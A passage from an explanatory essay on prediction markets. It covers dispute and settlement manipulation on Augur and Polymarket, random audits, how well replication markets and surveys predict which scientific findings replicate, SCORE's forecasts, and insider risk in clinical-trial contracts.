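| First report: yes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Challenge: no | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Challenge: yes | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| Challenge: no | 600 | 400 | 800 |

After each challenge, the leading outcome has twice as much staked on it as all the others combined. If it becomes final and its backers take the losing stakes, they earn a 50% return. That return gives honest people a reason to challenge a false report, and the rising stakes make it expensive to keep lying.

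A large enough dispute on Augur splits its token, REP, into separate versions, one for each outcome, and holders must choose between them. Holders should choose the true outcome if they expect traders to abandon a platform that settles markets falsely, because tokens on a platform without traders are worth little. This protection fails if attackers can win more from the contracts than they lose on their tokens.

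UMA settles disputes for Polymarket by a vote of its token holders, weighted by how many tokens each has staked. Voters submit sealed answers and reveal them later, and those in the minority pay a fine that goes to the majority. This is a form of peer prediction. Voting for the truth is an equilibrium if everyone expects the others to do so, but so is voting for whatever the largest holder is known to want. The fine may also be much smaller than a voter's bet on the contract. If it is 0.1% of the stake, a voter with $5 million staked loses only $5,000 for voting with the minority.

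Two Polymarket disputes in 2025 show different ways a vote can go wrong. In March, users traded about $7 million in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. It settled as "yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. One holder had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

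The second dispute was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers. Many news outlets called the outfit a suit, but the market settled as "no" in July, after more than $200 million in trading. Unlike the minerals market, which had a fairly clear answer that the voters got wrong, this one required voters to decide what counts as a suit. No system of stakes could have made the question precise after people had bet on it.

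### Trading to change the outcome

A trader can manipulate a settlement by changing the data behind it, without influencing any voters. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. The settlement price combines data from many exchanges, but it stays close to the price on Binance, the largest. A trader can buy the contract and then buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price to at least its starting level.

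After the contract opened in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the final ten seconds rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was close to even, which is when pushing the price is most likely to decide the outcome. In those periods, about a quarter of the late price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas the effect of real news would have lasted.

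Dai and colleagues classified the 10% of periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. When late trading went against the favourite in a nearly even contract, the underdog won 65% of the time, compared with 41% in normal periods. That difference is worth $2,400 to someone holding 10,000 contracts. Sides with a 90% to 100% chance just before the close lost 34% of the time when late trading went against them, compared with 1% normally.

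Dai and colleagues identified 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts as manipulators. In the suspect periods over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The accounts broke even the rest of the time. These profit figures are weaker evidence than the price reversals because Dai and colleagues chose the accounts by their gains in those same periods, so some may belong to traders who were just lucky.

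The best evidence comes from a rule change in August 2026, when Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, which soon covered the final 60 seconds. Pushing the price in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and late trading against the favourite changed the winner no more often than in normal periods. A fifteen-minute contract had shown little sign of manipulation even under the old rule, probably because ordinary trading has more time to move the price away from the line.

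Averaging would also help a self-resolving market, where the final price decides every payment. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging the reports of several late traders, mainly to reduce the effect of uninformed ones. Averaging would also reduce the effect of a single false report, but it wouldn't stop somebody who controls all the late accounts.

### Auditing a few claims at random

If an expert panel could settle any claim but costs too much to use on all of them, a sponsor can have it investigate a random sample. Suppose she opens markets on 1,000 claims and a thorough investigation costs $10,000, so investigating all of them would cost $10 million. Instead, she waits until trading ends, draws 20 claims at random and has the panel investigate those. She pays the contracts on these 20 according to the panel's findings, cancels the trades on the other 980 and returns the money.

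Traders don't know which claims the draw will select, so they have the same reason to be honest about each one. Their average profit would fall by a factor of 50 unless the sponsor multiplied b by 50. In the first example of Hanson's market maker, a verifier who moved the price from 50 to 80 cents with b = 100 expected to make $19.27. The table shows her position under each rule.

| | Every claim settled, b = 100 | 2% of claims settled, b = 5,000 |
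|---|---|---|
| Profit if settled as valid | $47.00 | $2,350 |
| Loss if settled as invalid | $91.63 | $4,581 |
| Average profit | $19.27 | $19.27 |

She now needs $4,581 to make the trade, even though she will probably get it back. For people who trade on many claims, the operator could accept one deposit to cover all their trades. Since only 20 contracts will pay, someone who made the same trade on all 1,000 could lose at most 20 × $4,581, or about $91,600, so a deposit of that size would be enough. She could lose the same amount if every claim settled with b = 100.

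The draw has to be independent of whether the claims are true. Suppose 80% of similar claims are valid, but the sponsor responds to complaints and so investigates invalid claims four times as often as valid ones. Half of the investigated claims will then be invalid, so a contract on one of these claims is worth 50 cents instead of 80. The sponsor can still investigate some subjects more often than others if she announces the rates in advance and adjusts b to match.

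Audits can also deter verifiers from giving matching reports without checking the work, which peer prediction allows. In Zhao and colleagues' example, two verifiers who both report "invalid" without checking each make 7.12 units more than honest ones. If the sponsor audits 2% of the stages, a fine of 360 units for calling sound work invalid would remove that gain. Honest verifiers would never be fined in that model, because they never mistake sound work for fraud.

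The investigators still have to reach the right answer, and the larger payments give traders more reason to bribe them. Random audits are therefore most useful when a reliable answer can be obtained but is expensive, such as when a laboratory can repeat an experiment.

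## What markets on scientific findings have predicted

In markets on scientific findings, researchers trade contracts on published results, and a laboratory usually settles them by repeating each study with new participants. A contract pays $1 if the replication succeeds, which usually means it finds an effect in the original direction with a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.) These markets are the most direct test so far of whether traders can tell sound scientific claims from unsound ones.

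### The main replication markets

*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) describes the market that grew out of Anna Dreber's conversation in a bar. The market covered 44 psychology studies, in two batches in 2012 and 2014. The first batch had 47 active traders and the second had 45, and the organisers gave each trader $100. Traders could read about the original study and the plan for the replication, and they traded for two weeks with Hanson's logarithmic market maker.

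Of the 41 replications that finished in time, 16 succeeded. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the market predicted 29 of the 41 outcomes correctly, or 71%. In a survey before trading began, the traders had estimated each study's chance of replicating. The average answer was right 58% of the time, and weighting the answers by self-rated expertise lowered this to 50%.

Three similar projects followed:

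- Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, gave 97 traders accounts worth $50 to bet on 18 experiments from two leading economics journals. Every final price was above 50 cents, so the market predicted that all 18 would replicate. Eleven did.
- Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, replicated 21 experiments. According to The Living Library, 206 volunteers started with $100 each.
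- Forsell and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting replication outcomes*, covered 24 psychology findings that many laboratories tested at once. The large combined samples allowed a much stricter threshold than 0.05.

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled the four projects in *Predicting replicability* (2021), leaving out one psychology study that had no survey answers. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (2026), Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues later ran two rounds of markets on classic psychology findings that students at the University of Hong Kong were replicating. The rounds had 64 and 50 traders, again with $50 each.

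| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average final price | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber and colleagues | 40 | 15 | $0.56 | 28 (70%) | 23 (58%) |
| Camerer and colleagues, economics | 18 | 11 | $0.75 | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) |
| Forsell and colleagues | 24 | 11 | $0.64 | 18 (75%) | 16 (67%) |
| Camerer and colleagues, *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 | $0.63 | 18 (86%) | 18 (86%) |
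| First four together | 103 | 50 | $0.63 | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 | 16 | $0.70 | 18 (64%) | 18 (64%) |

Traders were too optimistic in all five projects. Across the first four, the average price implied that 63% of findings would replicate, but only 49% did.

### How much trading added to a survey

The markets classified seven more of the 103 findings correctly than the surveys did, but Gordon and colleagues found that this gap could easily be due to chance. The markets also had a smaller average error, and that difference was statistically significant. With a successful replication counted as 1 and a failure as 0, market prices were off by 0.38 on average and survey averages by 0.42.

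Most of that advantage came from the markets' more extreme forecasts. An average of many opinions tends to stay near the middle, while trading pushed prices further from 50 cents. When Gordon and colleagues turned each survey answer into a yes or no and used the share of yes votes as the forecast, the survey's error fell to 0.39.

Chandrashekar and colleagues therefore doubt that the extra accuracy is worth the cost of running a market. They also note that every survey came just before a market, which may have made people answer more carefully than in a survey alone. In their own study, the Brier score, the average squared error, was 0.22 for the market and 0.24 for the survey. Someone who knew only that 57% of the findings would replicate, and gave each one a 57% chance, would have scored 0.245.

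### A rule that needs no traders

The original p-value predicts replication about as well as the markets. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a larger p-value. These rates imply that 46 findings were in the first group and 57 in the second. A rule that predicts replication for the first group and failure for the second is right about 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the markets.

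| Method | Predicted successes that replicated | Predicted failures that failed | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 47 of 72 (65%) | 28 of 31 (90%) | 75 (73%) |
| Survey average | 48 of 81 (59%) | 20 of 22 (91%) | 68 (66%) |
| Original p-value | 34 of 46 (74%) | 41 of 57 (72%) | 75 (73%) |

A low price reliably indicated that a finding would fail to replicate, as *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) also points out, but a high price was only weak evidence that it would succeed. Market prices also correlated better with the outcomes (0.58) than the p-value rule did (0.46), although that comparison puts the rule at a disadvantage because it has only two possible answers.

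In the economics project, the p-value and the original sample size each correlated more strongly with replication than the market price did. The organisers had given traders the p-value for each study, so traders could have used it.

People with no training in the field can also do better than chance. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology doctorate judged 27 findings and were right 59% of the time. Telling them how strong the original evidence was raised this to 67%. A study of COVID-19 research, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), found no significant difference between beginners and experienced forecasters.

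### Prices that settled within hours

The replication markets stayed open for about two weeks, and a typical market had about 76 trades. Gordon and colleagues found that 65% of the eventual reduction in error came in the first hour and 90% within a week. Trades near the end moved prices without consistently making them more accurate.

Few traders can have reanalysed a study in the first hour, and they had little financial reason to do so later. Dreber and colleagues' market used the same scale as the first example of Hanson's market maker, so a trader who read a paper closely and then moved its price from 50 to 80 cents could expect to make less than $20, which wouldn't pay a researcher for an afternoon. The markets seem mostly to have collected opinions that researchers already held, so they are a weak test of whether trading profits can pay for checking. Nobody has run a replication market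 with rewards large enough to cover the cost of a careful check.

### Choosing which studies to repeat

Even a rough forecast can help a sponsor decide where to spend money on replications. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) had 162 traders bet on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The team then tried to replicate the 12 with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest and 2 chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12.

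Like random audits, the two random picks gave traders a reason to correct even a price that was going to finish in the middle.

### SCORE: forecasts for 3,000 papers

In 2019 the US military's research agency, DARPA, began a much larger programme called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). According to The New York Times (2026), it grew out of the question of whether artificial intelligence could predict how trustworthy a study was, but human forecasters also took part. One team, Replication Markets, ran a play-money market with more than $100,000 in real prizes and expected about 500 forecasters, according to *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019). Another, repliCATS, asked small groups to discuss each claim and then combined their estimates.

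The two teams made forecasts for 3,000 papers, most of which nobody would ever replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checked the forecasts against 37 replications. Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%, a difference of about two papers. Given one finding that replicated and one that did not, each team's forecasts ranked the one that replicated higher 76% of the time. Discussion among repliCATS participants therefore worked about as well as trading on Replication Markets.

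The final results came out in April 2026. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. About 49% of the papers replicated, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), and the typical effect was less than half its original size.

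### Machines as forecasters

Statistical models had looked promising before SCORE reported its results. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained models on four replication projects and reached about 70% accuracy on held-out studies, similar to the markets' accuracy.

SCORE's three machine systems, including a prediction market in which all the traders were programs, did worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. Their designers had built them to predict experts' assessments, so the result doesn't show that a system trained on replication outcomes would fail. The systems also come from a programme that began in 2019, so they are a poor guide to what the language models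 of late 2026 can do.

The Center for Open Science then tested newer systems in a three-round contest. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that automated predictions got better at telling successes from failures, but still gave failed claims scores that were too high. Human traders also overrated claims that failed. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports more uneven results, with several poor scores.

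Chakravorti and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, found that markets in which people and programs traded together matched or beat markets of programs alone in most cases. This comparison does not show whether adding programs would improve a market of people.

### A forecast does not find the flaw

A trader can predict that a study will fail without knowing what is wrong with it. A p-value of 0.04 from a small sample is reason enough to sell, but it doesn't identify an error that the study's authors could correct. A reviewer in the ERROR project has to name the specific error, such as a faulty line of code or a missing adjustment.

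Replication also misses some flaws. A new study that repeated the faulty population adjustment in the police-killings paper could find the same pattern, and a contract on replication would then pay $1.

SCORE tested other kinds of checking separately. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts reanalysed the original data in their own way. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same result as the original, although 74% led to the same conclusion. Across the programme, the different measures of credibility were weakly related, so a high price on a replication contract is weak evidence that reanalysing the data would support the original finding.

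Nor is the price of a replication contract the probability that a hypothesis is true. Suppose a replication would detect a real effect 90% of the time and would succeed by luck 2.5% of the time if there were no effect. If q is the probability that the effect is real, the contract is worth

0.9q + 0.025(1 − q)

A price of 55 cents then means that q is 60%, and even a q of 100% would justify a price of only 90 cents. From 60%, q rises to 98% if the replication succeeds and drops to 13% if it fails.

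Dreber and colleagues used calculations of this kind to estimate that the typical hypothesis in their sample had a 9% chance of being true before anyone tested it, and a 56% chance after the original publication. In a blog post, Gelman (2015) liked the project but objected to calling such hypotheses "true" or "false". The objection matters most when an effect exists but is much smaller than the original study reported.

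### Real effects that fail to replicate

A replication of a real effect can fail because the new study is too small. Teams often choose a sample large enough to detect the original effect 90% of the time. If the true effect is half as large, the same sample detects it only about 37% of the time. A trader who was certain that the effect was real, but half the reported size, should pay no more than 37 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the replication succeeds.

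Some of the traders' apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct judgments about the science. Dreber and colleagues suggest repeating the studies that failed to replicate despite high prices. Gordon and colleagues agree that weak replications may explain part of the traders' optimism in the first psychology and economics projects.

The *Nature* and *Science* project dealt with this problem by collecting more data if a first attempt failed, until it had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size. This precaution was sensible because the effects in the replications were about 50% smaller than in the originals, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). The market and the survey both had their best results in this project. That could be luck, since there were only 21 findings, but we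 would expect it if better replications settle contracts more accurately.

### Small samples and free money

The individual projects are too small to support firm conclusions. Camerer and colleagues simulated their economics market, assuming that every price was the true probability. With only 18 findings and fairly high prices throughout, they would have found a statistically significant link between prices and outcomes only about 15% of the time. The weak link they found is therefore poor evidence that the market failed.

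Adding Chandrashekar and colleagues' 28 findings to the first 103 brings the total to 131. Market predictions were correct for 93 of these (71%) and survey predictions for 86 (66%). This shows that researchers know something about which results will hold up, but the evidence is not enough to conclude that markets classify findings better than surveys.

Critics can also object that the traders were betting the organisers' money and could not lose their own. In at least two of the projects, money left uninvested was worth nothing at the end, so even a trader with no opinion about a study had a reason to bet. But traders earned more when they were right, and an unsubsidised market on an obscure experiment would probably have attracted nobody. The size of the stakes also seems to have made little difference, since Camerer and colleagues paid nothing for accurate survey answers and still got forecasts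 as good as the market's.

### Inside knowledge and clinical trials

People who run a replication may learn the result before trading ends. When Dreber and colleagues' first market closed, the replicators already knew eight of the results. They had agreed to keep the results secret, and the rules barred them from betting on their own studies. Camerer and colleagues excluded the original authors from the economics market. Chandrashekar and colleagues asked volunteers whether they had inside information and turned one away. These rules rely partly on honesty, but cheating would have paid little. Someone with a $100 account who knew that a study had failed to replicate could have made at most $49 if the price was 50 cents when they started betting.

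Much more money is at stake in medicine. On 16 July 2026 Kalshi launched 13 contracts on the outcomes of clinical drug trials, according to Semafor's *Kalshi bets on Wall Street* (2026). It also lists contracts on decisions by the US drug regulator, the FDA. Each contract settles on a public document chosen in advance, such as an approval letter or a trial's registered main outcome, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Prediction Markets Meet Pharma*. Kalshi says that people with material nonpublic information may not trade.

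Suppose a trial's statistician learns that a drug has failed while the contract on its success still trades at 60 cents. She could buy 10,000 contracts on its failure for $4,000 and collect $10,000 when the company announces the result. Hanson welcomed such trades in his neutrino story, and they move the price towards the truth sooner. But her profit comes from other traders, who may leave if they expect to lose to insiders. Trial staff who have bet on failure also have a reason to recruit patients slowly or handle data carelessly.

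Kalshi and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates prediction markets in the US, have shown that they will enforce bans on insider trading. In April 2026 Kalshi disciplined three political candidates who had bet on their own campaigns, and the commission filed its first insider-trading complaint over event contracts, against a soldier who allegedly used classified intelligence to trade on Polymarket. Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets* notes that the charges quickly followed the trades. Candidates are easy to identify, but a large clinical trial may have hundreds of staff at many hospitals, any of whom could pass a hint to a friend.

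Bioethicists also worry about bias and misleading signals about a drug's value, according to AJMC's *FAQ* (2026). An approval contract priced at 90 cents shows that traders expect the FDA to approve the drug, not that the drug works well. Patients who misread the price might join or leave a trial because of it.

Lane (2026), in *Bettor Up*, discusses predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. Suppose a trial's chance of success is 30% plus 0.4 times the price, because patients are more willing to join a trial that looks promising. A price of 50 cents is then correct, since 30% plus 20% is 50%. If a large bet pushed the price down to 40 cents, the chance of success would drop to 46%. Other traders could profit by buying at 40 cents, which would tend to push the price back up, but any patients who had left might not return.
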